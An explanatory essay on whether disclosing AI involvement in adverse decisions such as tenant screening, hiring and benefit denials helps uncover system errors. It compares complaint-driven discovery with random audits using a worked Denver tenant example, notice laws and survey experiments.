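# Disclosure of AI involvement as a way of discovering system errors

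## Disclosure, system errors and internal evaluation

Companies and public agencies use software, much of it built with machine learning, to help decide who gets a loan, an apartment, a job interview or a welfare benefit. A growing number of laws require them to disclose this to the people affected. The usual argument for disclosure is that fairness requires letting people know how they were judged and giving them a chance to respond. A more practical argument is that some people who learn about the software will challenge its results, and some of those challenges may expose faults that the developer's tests missed. The strength of this second argument depends on what is disclosed, since "disclosure" can mean very different amounts of information.

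### One refusal, four levels of disclosure

Suppose that in February 2027 a landlord in Denver rejects a nurse's apartment application after buying a risk score from a tenant-screening company. The company's software searches court and credit records to predict which applicants will miss their rent. The nurse scored badly because the software had added to her file the eviction of another woman with the same name.

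If the nurse learns only that the landlord has refused her, she may blame her income or guess that someone else applied first. She can complain, but not about anything specific.

If a rejection letter tells an apartment applicant that an AI contributed to the decision, she learns that a score counted against her, that a company sells the scoring software, and that other people have probably been refused apartments because of it. She may become more suspicious, and she can now write to the company as well. But she still doesn't know what went wrong, or even whether the score was unfair.

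A third level of disclosure covers the reasons and the data. Now the letter lists a 2021 eviction in Pueblo, where the nurse has never lived. She knows the eviction isn't hers, which neither the landlord nor the screening company knows, and she can prove it with an old lease.

The fourth level is access to the system itself: its code, data, records of past results, or at least the chance to run test cases. With this access, an expert working for the nurse could find that the software matches court records to applicants by surname, first initial and year of birth, and so attributes strangers' evictions to people with common names.

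The levels of disclosure need not come in this order. A refusal letter under US credit law gives reasons but need not mention an AI. A sign in a rental office can announce an AI without giving any reasons. So if people catch more errors when a letter includes both, the reasons may explain the improvement, rather than the disclosure that an AI was involved. It is easy to credit the disclosure by mistake, because much of the real-world evidence comes from letters that give reasons but never mention AI.

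### Wrong decisions and defects

The nurse's refusal is a wrong decision, meaning a single decision that the facts and rules do not support. The loose matching rule is a defect, meaning a fault in the data, code, model or procedure that can produce many wrong decisions. Her old lease proves that the decision was wrong, but not that there is a defect. Her letter would look the same if a clerk had mistyped one case number, in which case hers would be the only bad file and correcting it would solve the problem.

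*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways an automated decision can go wrong. Inaccurate, biased or irrelevant training data is a defect, and so is software that does not follow the law it is supposed to apply. Bad data about one individual may be an isolated mistake or a sign of a wider problem. A human reviewer may misread an unclear recommendation, which becomes a defect in the procedure if the screen regularly misleads reviewers. A tool that works with probabilities will get some cases wrong even when everyone has done everything properly. This makes it harder to learn from complaints, because a confirmed wrong decision may not point to any fault that can be repaired.

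Defects can also go unnoticed when a decision is correct. If the nurse's income had been below the landlord's minimum, the refusal would have been correct even though her file still contained the false eviction, and she would probably have had no reason to check the file.

### Contestability

Landau and colleagues define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". After a workshop in January 2024 with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates, they made recommendations about decisions by US government agencies. They call notice an essential prerequisite for contestability and ask for two kinds. Public notice should come before an agency adopts a system, so that people can challenge the whole system before it harms many of them. Individual notice should contain enough detail for the person affected to see how the agency reached the decision and what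 they must present to contest it.

Landau and colleagues also write that contesting can be "a valuable way to discover systemic errors". They recommend that agencies monitor the volume and nature of the challenges they receive, since a high rate may suggest flaws in the system. Both points are expert judgement rather than measured results.

Protecting a person is different from finding a fault in a system. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it exists to protect individuals. A landlord who quietly reverses the nurse's refusal protects her but leaves the matching rule unchanged.

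Lyons and colleagues also separate contesting from "recourse", a narrower idea from computer science. Recourse means telling a refused person what to change to get a different result, such as earning $400 more a month, on the assumption that the decision was correct. A notice written with recourse in mind may therefore help applicants but reveal very few errors, because it leads them to improve their files even when they should dispute what the files say.

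### What internal evaluation catches and misses

The screening company might have been expected to find the matching rule through internal evaluation, meaning the tests, validation studies and quality reviews that a developer or operator runs or pays for. This usually begins before release. The developer sets aside past cases with known outcomes, has the model score them, and counts how often the scores match the outcomes, both overall and for groups such as women or older applicants. A careful operator then tries the system on live cases. After launch, staff may reread a sample of decisions and watch for changes in the mix of applicants or the share of refusals.

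Past cases may not resemble later ones, because they come from particular places and years, and often from already-cleaned files. Landau and colleagues want agencies to pilot systems on real data, with people from the communities where the systems will operate, and to repeat the pilots after any nontrivial change.

The company can check its predictions only for applicants who got an apartment, since nobody finds out whether the people it kept out would have paid their rent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the software wrongly approves someone, the missed rent appears in the landlord's books, but no record shows that it wrongly refused the nurse.

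Wrong inputs about one person are hard to detect for a related reason. The test checks whether the score fits the file, and the nurse's score fits her file, but part of that file describes someone else. Where the company knows the outcome, a case like hers looks like an ordinary misprediction. If a model misjudges 8 per cent of 10,000 test files, it makes 800 errors. A matching fault that spoils one prediction in 2,000 would account for about five of them, and probably no one would examine those five. Across a million applicants, the same fault would affect 500 people.

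Other faults begin only after testing. For example, an operator may connect the software to a new database and lose the field that marks a court case as dismissed, or a landlord may set a stricter cut-off than the developer intended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a state law that starts to apply in January 2027, will require developers to tell operators about updates likely to change a system's results, including changes to default settings. That should help with faults that come from the developer, but it will not help much with those an operator introduces.

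Finally, internal evaluation depends on a company wanting to find errors. Review costs money, and a company that finds a defect may owe repairs or damages. The nurse suffers most of the harm from the wrong refusal, while the landlord, with other applicants waiting, hardly notices. Companies do have some incentive to look, since a lender, for example, loses profit on every sound borrower it refuses, but it is probably weaker than the nurse's. Lyons and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on a similar worry about appeals, that a company whose interests differ from its users' may not give them an adequate process or fair results.

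### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have older terms for this. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect its supervision of federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities for violations on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone raises the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms. With patrols, they argued, Congress spends much of its time on conduct that troubles nobody, and because it only samples, it misses violations that do trouble somebody. Fire alarms also shift much of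 the burden onto the people who complain.

Internal evaluation is mostly patrol work. Random audits are also patrol work, because they fully review randomly drawn decisions whether or not anyone complained. Disclosure belongs to the alarm system, which depends on complaints, since the nurse cannot challenge a score she has never heard of. The hypothesis behind using disclosure to find errors is that affected people have information and motives that evaluators lack. The nurse knows where she has lived, and she wants the apartment. Her complaint would also provide information about the people the company refused, for whom it has no outcome data.

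Finding errors through disclosure depends on people contesting decisions. This takes time, paperwork and sometimes a lawyer, and Landau and colleagues note that low-income people find it especially difficult. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system works. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires notice of hiring software, the responsible agency received very few complaints, while state auditors found many more possible violations than the agency had. These concerned the notice and audit rules rather than wrong hiring decisions, but the agency had much the same difficulty learning of them. People also complain about correct decisions they dislike, so somebody has to sort the complaints. Each person also sees only their own file, so the nurse can show that the eviction is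 not hers but cannot check the files of the other 499 people.

### The notice duties now in law

What people learn in practice depends on which law covers the decision. The table shows the status of the main duties on 5 December 2026.

| What the person learns | In force | Adopted, with a later start |
|---|---|---|
| There was a decision | US credit law: notice of a refusal | Colorado: notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome, from 1 January 2027 |
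| An AI contributed | GDPR Articles 13–15 and 22: fully automated decisions with serious effects. Illinois: AI in employment decisions. EU AI Act Article 86: the AI's role, on request (effect before December 2027 unclear) | Colorado and California: notice before use, from 1 January 2027. EU AI Act Article 26(11): from 2 December 2027 |
| Reasons and data | US credit law: main reasons, and a route to the credit report used. GDPR: the logic involved, and the person's own data on request. EU AI Act Article 86: main elements of the decision, on request (same doubt) | Colorado: types and sources of data, on request. California: how the system processed the person's data and what it produced, on request |
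| Access to the system | None | None |

"US credit law" here means the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with its Regulation B, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers some refusals of jobs, housing and insurance. Both acts require a letter called an adverse-action notice, which does not have to mention AI.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to know about fully automated decisions and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22(3), which Lyons and colleagues quote, adds the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. These protections cover fully automated decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can count as one when a lender draws strongly on it.

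The EU AI Act goes further. Article 26(11) requires organisations that use certain "high-risk" systems, including many in hiring, credit and public benefits, to tell people when those systems are used on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty, along with the others for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duty to inform people applies from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned.

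That delay did not cover Article 86. Under the wording of the *EU AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026 and lets an affected person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, even when a human takes the final step. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to these uses until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

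Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when AI is used for covered employment purposes. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that, as of June 2026, state officials had postponed the detailed rules on what the notice must contain and when employers must give it.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's and California's rules, which both take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue. They do not cover small landlords, or landlords who understand the score, weigh it against other information and have the authority to depart from it. Where the rules apply, people can learn how the system processed their information and what output it produced, and the business must generally offer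 either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

Colorado's law covers many more decisions but requires less information about each. It has no size threshold and applies wherever an automated output materially influences the result. The nurse would get a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role within 30 days. On request, she could learn the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. She could have false data corrected and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", but she could not demand that the score itself be corrected. The version number might matter more than it seems to, because it would let two strangers discover that the same release was used in refusing them both. However, the law gives them no way to find each other, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. Most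 of its duties do not apply to health-care bodies covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, and insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute count as compliant.

It is uncertain how firmly Colorado will apply these requirements at first. The implementing rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies had only a statement to rely on, which said that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that a suit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement. But that suit challenged the 2024 law, which the new one replaces, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start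 date.

None of these laws gives an affected person access to the system itself. Colorado's law lets a company withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is withholding something. For government systems, *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agencies write contracts that bar contractors from using trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge. Under the current notice duties, the nurse could probably find out about the eviction in Pueblo, but to see the rule that put it in her file she would most likely need a lawsuit and a court order for the code.

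## How a notice leads to a confirmed error, in numbers

Several steps separate the nurse's rejection letter from a confirmed mistake, and people drop out at each of them. She has to read the letter, suspect that the decision is wrong, decide to contest it and convince whoever reviews her challenge. The number of mistakes that come to light this way is a product:

confirmed errors = E × a × s × c × v

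*E* is the number of wrong adverse decisions. *a* is the share of people wrongly refused who receive and read the notice, *s* is the share of those readers who suspect an error, and *c* is the share of those who suspect an error who contest the decision. *v* is the share of these valid challenges that review confirms. The product *a* × *s* × *c* is the reporting rate, the share of wrong decisions that the affected people contest.

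The factors multiply, so one very low value can cancel out high values for all the others. For example, if nobody thinks to appeal, appeals will uncover no errors, even if they are free and the reviewer is excellent.

In the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described a similar chain in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. Its steps are naming (seeing that one has been injured), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They argued that most people drop out at the early steps, before any court or agency hears of them. They also suspected that reforms such as small claims courts and waived fees mainly help people who have already got past those steps. In the formula, raising *c* does nothing for people who never suspected an error.

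### What each level of disclosure can change

| Factor | Disclosure that can raise it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| a: reads the notice | Telling people that there was a decision | Language, delivery, whether the notice is a letter or a sign on a wall |
| s: suspects an error | Telling them that an AI contributed; giving reasons and data; access to the system, for faults that one file does not show | How visible the mistake is |
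| c: contests | Giving reasons and data; possibly telling them that an AI contributed | Stakes, cost, trust, fear of retaliation |
| v: review confirms the error | Giving reasons and data; access to the system | The reviewer's skill, independence and authority |

None of the four levels changes E directly, though an operator who expects complaints may take more care.

Disclosing that an AI was involved mainly raises *s* and perhaps *c*. It can't raise *v* much, because it gives the nurse no fact to dispute. It may also make correctly refused people suspicious, which gives reviewers more work without confirming more errors. Disclosing the reasons and data is more selective, because an eviction on the list will alarm only someone who was never evicted.

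Raising one factor can also lower another. A notice that makes many readers slightly suspicious raises *s*, but the newly suspicious readers have little evidence of an error, so a smaller share of them may contest.

### Reports and a random audit compared

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a company issues 20,000 refusals in a year and that 1,000 of them are wrong. If *a* = 0.6, 600 of the wrongly refused people read their notices. If *s* = 0.3, 180 of those readers suspect an error, and if *c* = 0.2, 36 of them contest. If *v* = 0.7, review confirms about 25 errors. If the notice raised *s* to 0.4 and changed nothing else, review would confirm about 34.

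Now suppose auditors who never make mistakes fully review 500 random refusals. Since 5 per cent of all refusals are wrong, they should also find about 25 errors.

The audit's 25 errors are more informative because they come from a random sample, which gives an error rate of 5 per cent, plus or minus about two points. The 25 errors found through reports are mixed with challenges from people the company correctly refused. If 5 per cent of the correctly refused readers suspect an error, and a fifth of those contest, they add 114 challenges. The reviewers then look at 150 challenges and reverse 25 decisions, a reversal rate of 17 per cent, which is more than three times the true error rate. However, the reviewers find an error in one of every six files they open, compared with one in twenty for the auditors.

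A proof in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows how far such selection can distort an average. In its example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an auditor checks every case scoring above 0.5 but very few of the rest. If the outcomes match the scores, the true average is 0.5, but the average among the checked cases is close to 0.75. If higher scores go with lower outcomes instead, the checked average is close to 0.25. So a reversal rate can be higher or lower than the error rate, and no one can tell which from the reversal rate alone.

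### How often people report

The example's reporting rate, a × s × c, is 3.6 per cent. By coincidence, a Dutch hospital study found the same rate. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) started with 498 adverse events (injuries from medical care rather than from the illness) that an expert review had identified in 5,375 patient records. They then searched the hospitals' files for a complaint, legal claim or staff incident report about each event. They found one for only 18 of the 498, and staff had reported ten of those. An adverse event isn't the same as a wrong decision, and many of these events were probably unavoidable, so some patients had little to complain about. But unlike most complaint statistics, the study includes a count of the events that nobody reported.

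Drug safety researchers face the same problem. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that doctors and patients report only 5 to 10 per cent of side effects. It also notes that reports to the European database increased after legal changes in 2012, apparently because the public reported more non-serious reactions. Easier reporting may therefore add more minor cases than important ones.

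People seem much more likely to complain when they have lost more. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) counted how many victims had complained in nine US fraud cases where company records identified them. In the five cases where victims typically lost $30 to $110, there were 0.35 to 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the four where they typically lost about $500 or more, there were 28 to 144. The frauds differed in other ways too, so the size of the loss may not explain the whole gap. Still, a person refused an apartment is probably more likely to complain than one who pays slightly too much for insurance.

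Where people take their complaints also matters. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed US retail and food workers for *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* and found that 26.5 per cent of those who experienced a violation of labour standards complained, mostly to management. Only 1.4 per cent went to a state or federal agency. If applicants likewise complain only to their landlords, the screening company may never hear of the problem, and no regulator will see a pattern.

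None of these studies tested an AI notice, but they show that reporting rates can differ several hundredfold. The 25 confirmed errors in the example could easily have been one or two, or more than a hundred.

### A rare defect

Twenty-five confirmed errors may each have a different cause. To find a defect, someone has to see several errors with the same cause. Suppose that the loose matching rule accounts for 40 of the 20,000 refusals, and that the company would notice a pattern after three confirmed cases (an arbitrary threshold).

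The random audit covers one refusal in 40, so on average it should find one of these cases. It has a 36 per cent chance of finding none and about an 8 per cent chance of finding three or more.

The number of confirmed cases that reports yield depends on what the victims can see. If the letter lists the false eviction, almost every reader will spot it and many will be angry enough to act. With *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, and the other factors as before, reports yield about 7.6 confirmed cases and a better than 98 per cent chance of at least three. Auditors would have to review about 3,800 refusals to expect as many. If the letter gives only "insufficient score" as the reason, *s* might be 0.02 and *c* 0.2. Reports then yield 0.07 confirmed cases, so even one is unlikely.

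| Defect | Cases from reports | Chance of three or more | Cases from audit of 500 | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits 40; victims can see it and half of those contest | 7.6 | over 98% | 1 | 8% |
| Hits 40; victims can see it but only a tenth of those contest | 1.5 | 19% | 1 | 8% |
| Hits 40; victims cannot see it | 0.07 | almost 0% | 1 | 8% |
| Hits 400; victims cannot see it | 0.7 | 3% | 10 | over 99% |

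These figures assume that people decide independently whether to contest. But a news story or a tenants' group can prompt many people to contest at once, so reports may come in bursts after a long period with none.

The case for reports also assumes that many people will notice things that a small team of experts misses. Software security provides some support for this, because companies run "bug bounty" programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 such programmes. They found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, but the total grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, with twice as many researchers associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs. They conclude that each newcomer brings a different mix of skills and habits,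 and that a programme gains more from recruiting new people than from keeping its best performers.

Affected people differ from one another at least as much as security researchers do. But bounty hunters are skilled, expect payment, and can probe a system repeatedly. The nurse gets one result and can't test whether a different surname would have changed it. The bounty data support the value of having many different examiners, but they don't show that many complaints would find errors as well as bounty hunters do.

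Maillart and colleagues also found that discoveries became less frequent after a programme's launch, as bugs became harder to find and researchers moved to newer programmes. Complaints may similarly decline once a company has fixed its visible mistakes, so a fall in confirmed errors could mean that the remaining ones are harder to see.

### The blind spots of reports

People rarely contest a mistake that benefits them. The software might miss a real eviction because the tenant has since changed her name, and she has no reason to point this out. The formula excludes such errors because E counts only adverse decisions. The same loose rule could produce both kinds of error, but a company that learned only from complaints would correct only the harsh ones.

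An audit limited to refusals would also miss mistakes in the claimant's favour. US unemployment insurance avoids this by auditing both payments and denials. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, most states investigate at least 480 randomly chosen payments a year, and the ten smallest programmes at least 360. Every state also samples 150 denials of each of three types. Investigators reconstruct the claims with newly verified evidence, so they can find overpayments that recipients would not report.

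Other errors are invisible to the person they harm. Felstiner and colleagues describe shipyard workers who assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became grounds for a claim only when workers stopped seeing this as normal. Job applicants could similarly fail to notice that a model marks down everyone from one college, because each rejection seems plausible in a competitive market. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) make this point about discrimination in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, arguing that people may not be able to recognise it until they can compare their cases with others. They propose statistical tests on pooled reports, but note that reports alone can't show how often people report real harms or imagined ones.

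A complaint about a total can be much more useful for finding faulty training data than complaints about single cases. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) studied how to trace a model's mistakes back to such data. One example is a shop whose checkout software stops recording some customers' purchases, so its model learns to predict that similar customers will leave. Standard checks look for training records that fit the model badly, so they can miss a systematic error that the model has learned well. In the experiments, one complaint that a total looked wrong could locate the faulty records better than hundreds of individually labelled mispredictions. Such a complaint requires overall figures, which a manager or journalist might have but an applicant with one letter would not.

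Finally, some people see the mistake and still don't contest it. Raval compared complaints with known victims by neighbourhood. As the share of Black residents rose from zero to 100 per cent, complaints per victim fell by 61 per cent. The equivalent fall for Hispanic residents was 43 per cent. Raval thinks lower social trust is a likelier cause than lack of information, because the gap was no smaller among victims who lost thousands of dollars, who would know about the loss and have good reason to find out where to complain. If that is right, better notices may raise the total number of complaints but leave this gap in place.

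Similar gaps appear even when complaining takes only a phone call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. They used duplicate reports to distinguish neighbourhoods with few problems from those that seldom report them. Once a first report shows that a tree is down, the speed of further reports shows how readily people there report. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, and in New York the faster ones tended to be richer, whiter and better educated. The method relies on many people passing the same tree, so it would rarely work for refusals, because usually only one person receives each refusal.

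Fear of retaliation may also keep workers from complaining, according to Weil and colleagues, who found that unionised workers complained to government eight times as often as other workers. A tenant who needs a reference from her current landlord might keep quiet for a similar reason. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared industries under US wage and safety laws and found that actual compliance explained only a small part of the differences in complaints, perhaps because of such influences.

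### Why reports and audits work better together

An audit is more likely to find a defect the more decisions the defect affects, whether or not victims can see it. Whether a defect gets reported depends heavily on what victims can see and whether they act. Reports are therefore better at finding rare, obvious defects, while audits are better at finding common, hidden ones, and both may miss defects that are rare and hidden.

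The unemployment audits show that a modest sample can reveal a common problem. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of all denials over the previous decade were improper, so the 5 per cent in the example above is not extreme. In 2023 California's auditors examined 134 denials for insufficient past earnings. In 27 of them, the state had recalculated the claimant's earnings but had not applied its alternative earnings periods. About 90 per cent of those 27 denials were improper, compared with under 2 per cent of the denials where there had been no recalculation. The state can use this difference to decide where to look, although it doesn't prove that a single defect was responsible. The problem was easy to find in a modest sample because the category made up a fifth of the denials examined, whereas the matching rule affects only one refusal in 500.

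Audits can also measure how many errors the reports miss. The Department of Labor calculates an "adjusted" rate that excludes improper denials that an appeal or the agency itself had already corrected. The gap between the full and adjusted rates shows how many of these errors the normal channels had caught before the auditors finished. A private company could make the same comparison. If its audit suggested 1,000 wrong refusals and its complaints process had confirmed 25, the process would be catching about one in 40.

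Complaints can direct auditors to problems that a random sample would probably miss. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a comparison of audit systems in several industries, finds that some regulators choose their targets at random while others use risk or complaints. The US Food and Drug Administration uses both risk and complaints to monitor drugs already on sale. *Outsider Oversight* recommends this kind of targeting when attention is limited, but warns that voluntary reports can be unreliable and biased. A company that audits only where people complain will miss problems that nobody reports, so it needs to keep part of the sample random.

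There is less evidence that the two methods find different errors in practice. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* tried five ways of finding harm to patients, including a patient survey and a review of 150 randomly selected records, and no event was found by more than one method. This is only limited support for combining methods, because the 150 records covered fewer than 4 per cent of the patients. With so small a sample, the reviewers would have come across few of the events found by other methods, even if record review could detect them.

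Real auditors are also less reliable than the perfect ones in the example. According to the Department of Labor's 2024 figures, investigators completed 56 per cent of their reviews of earnings-related denials without interviewing the claimant. They could still consult employers and official records, but they too might miss a false entry that only the claimant would recognise.

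## Whether people contest more when told that an AI was involved

Telling people that an AI was involved in a decision may lead more of them to suspect a mistake, and more of those who do to contest the decision. Real refusal letters are poor evidence for either effect, because letters that mention an AI usually differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, they may come from a different kind of company or give fuller reasons. An experiment can change only the decision-maker and keep everything else the same.

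### The RAND experiment

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), published by the US research institute RAND Corporation, reports an experiment in which 5,000 US adults read two short stories about refusals. In the hiring story, a well-qualified job seeker sends in a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. In the benefits story, a state agency flags an unemployment claim as possibly fraudulent and denies it, although the claimant meets the requirements. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned readers to a version in which an AI algorithm assessed the person or an otherwise identical version in which staff did.

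Readers then judged the process and rated how likely they would be to take various steps if the refusal had happened to them. The published figures for these steps cover only readers who had called the process unfair.

| Share of readers (per cent) | Hiring, human | Hiring, AI | Benefits, human | Benefits, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the process unfair | 23.4* | 65.3* | 41.5* | 70.0* |
| Thought it might pick the wrong people or make too many errors | 59.8* | 79.8* | 56.1* | 72.4* |
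| *Of those who called it unfair, likely to:* | | | | |
| complain or appeal | 46.0 | 48.5 | 79.8* | 87.2* |
| sue on their own | 27.5 | 24.6 | 41.0 | 43.4 |
| join a class action | 41.7* | 48.0* | 55.8* | 61.1* |
| do nothing | 56.7 | 56.5 | 32.6* | 23.8* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the AI and human versions.

The AI versions raised readers' suspicion of a mistake by 20 percentage points in the hiring story and 16 in the benefits story, but raised suspicion of bias by only about three points in each. This matters for finding errors because someone who suspects a mistake can start by checking her own file, whereas someone who suspects bias usually needs to see other people's results.

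The effect on perceived fairness was largest where readers had the least evidence of an error. The hiring story gives no clear sign of one, since employers turn down good candidates for many legitimate reasons, yet the AI version raised the share of readers who called the process unfair by 42 percentage points. In the benefits story, where the agency had clearly made a mistake, the share rose by 28 points. Neither story describes a correct refusal, so the experiment can't show how many people who were rightly refused would be alarmed by an AI notice. But if the word "algorithm" can raise this much suspicion without an obvious mistake, it will probably alarm many of them too.

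### Whether suspicion turns into action

Among readers who called the process unfair, the AI label made little difference to what they said they would do. The label raised the share who said they would complain or appeal by 2.5 points in the hiring story, which could be chance, and by 7.4 points in the benefits story. Treyger and colleagues summarize that people were slightly more likely to take legal action against an algorithm's decision. This fits the table, except that readers of the hiring story were slightly less likely to say they would sue over the AI's decision, a difference that could also be chance.

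However, these comparisons include only people who called the process unfair, so they leave out most of the label's possible effect. The researchers assigned the stories at random, but not who would find them unfair. Of the 2,560 people who read about human recruiters, 600 called the process unfair, compared with 1,593 of the 2,440 who read about an algorithm. The 600 were probably readier than most to object to things. Many of the 1,593 would presumably have accepted the same refusal from a human, so one might expect them to be less committed and to lower the average willingness to act. Yet the average stayed level or rose for almost every kind of action.

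A better measure is the share of all readers who both called the process unfair and said they were likely to complain or appeal. The published figures imply that this share was 32 per cent for the AI version of the hiring story and 11 per cent for the human version. For the benefits story, the shares were 61 and 33 per cent. The AI label nearly tripled the share for hiring and nearly doubled it for benefits, mostly because many more people thought the process was unfair.

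This calculation probably overstates the effect, because it leaves out people who thought the process fair but would have appealed anyway. There could be many of them in the benefits story, since a claimant may accept that honest officials make mistakes and still want the money. If half of the readers who called the benefits process fair would also have appealed, the gap between the AI and human versions would shrink from 28 points to about 14. In the hiring story, people who think the process fair have less reason to complain. If a tenth of them would do so, the gap would fall from 21 points to about 17.

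Treyger and colleagues asked readers who planned to do nothing for their reasons. The answers give no sign that an algorithm discourages people from complaining, as it might if they couldn't tell who was responsible for its decision. In the hiring story, 44 per cent of those who read about an AI thought their chances of success were low, compared with 61 per cent of those who read about human recruiters. Difficulty in working out whom to blame was also a slightly less common reason in the AI versions of both stories. However, so few people answered these questions that the researchers left the results out of their main findings.

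### How the stories differ from a real notice

Without a notice duty, the nurse in Denver would get a letter that doesn't mention whether an AI or the company's staff assessed her. Many applicants probably guess that large companies use software, so a notice would tell them little. The experiment compares an AI with a human rather than with no information about the assessor, so it may exaggerate the effect of a notice.

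The AI in the stories also makes the decision alone. Most of the new notice duties cover software that merely contributes to a decision, and a letter saying "automated tools assisted our team" would probably alarm fewer people.

The readers were also unusually attentive, because the researchers replaced people who failed their checks, and they report that a substantial number did. One check asked readers who had made the decision in the story they had just read. The results therefore describe people who noticed the AI. A real notice may be one sentence in a long application form, where people could miss it.

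Repetition might strengthen or weaken the effect. Among people who read the AI version of the benefits story, 74 per cent called the process unfair if they had already read about an AI recruiter, versus 65 per cent if they had read about a human one. But they read the two stories minutes apart, and someone who sees the same notice on 80 job applications may stop paying attention to it.

The label's effect also differed by race. In the hiring story, it raised suspicion of inaccuracy by 23 points among non-Hispanic white readers and by 16 among everyone else. This difference was much smaller in the benefits story. A notice that alarms white applicants more than others could widen the racial gap in complaints that Raval found. But among readers who called the AI hiring process unfair, white readers were somewhat more likely to say they would do nothing, so the gap could also narrow. Treyger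 and colleagues are less confident in their subgroup results than in those for the whole sample.

### Why people want an appeal

People may contest an AI's decision to correct a mistake or because they object to being judged by a machine. Their motive affects what a company can learn from their complaints. A less accurate system should attract more challenges if people contest because they suspect errors, but if they contest on principle, an accurate system may attract almost as many.

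Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, a method used in market research to find out which product features matter to buyers. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. Every system used AI, but the features varied at random. The AI might decide alone or share the work with a human. The system might wrongly reject 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. It might or might not offer an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection (called an appeal in the paper), or an independent audit for bias.

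Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, rather than AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, rather than AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
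| Appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued an appeal about the same whether the error rate was 10 or 30 per cent. If they wanted appeals mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued one more at the higher rate, because a qualified applicant would be three times as likely to need it. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one, so Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than five points as negligible. The change passed that test and would have passed a stricter one set at three points.

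Job seekers slightly preferred a system in which the AI suggests and a human decides to one in which the AI screens applications first. Only the first system lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject, so it should be better at correcting mistaken rejections. But here too, the preference was no stronger when the AI made more mistakes.

Full automation also did not make people value appeals more. An appeal was worth about 2.5 points more when a human was already involved than when the AI decided alone, though this difference disappeared under another standard statistical model. If being told about the AI made people want a review because they distrusted machines, we would expect an appeal to be worth more when the AI decided alone.

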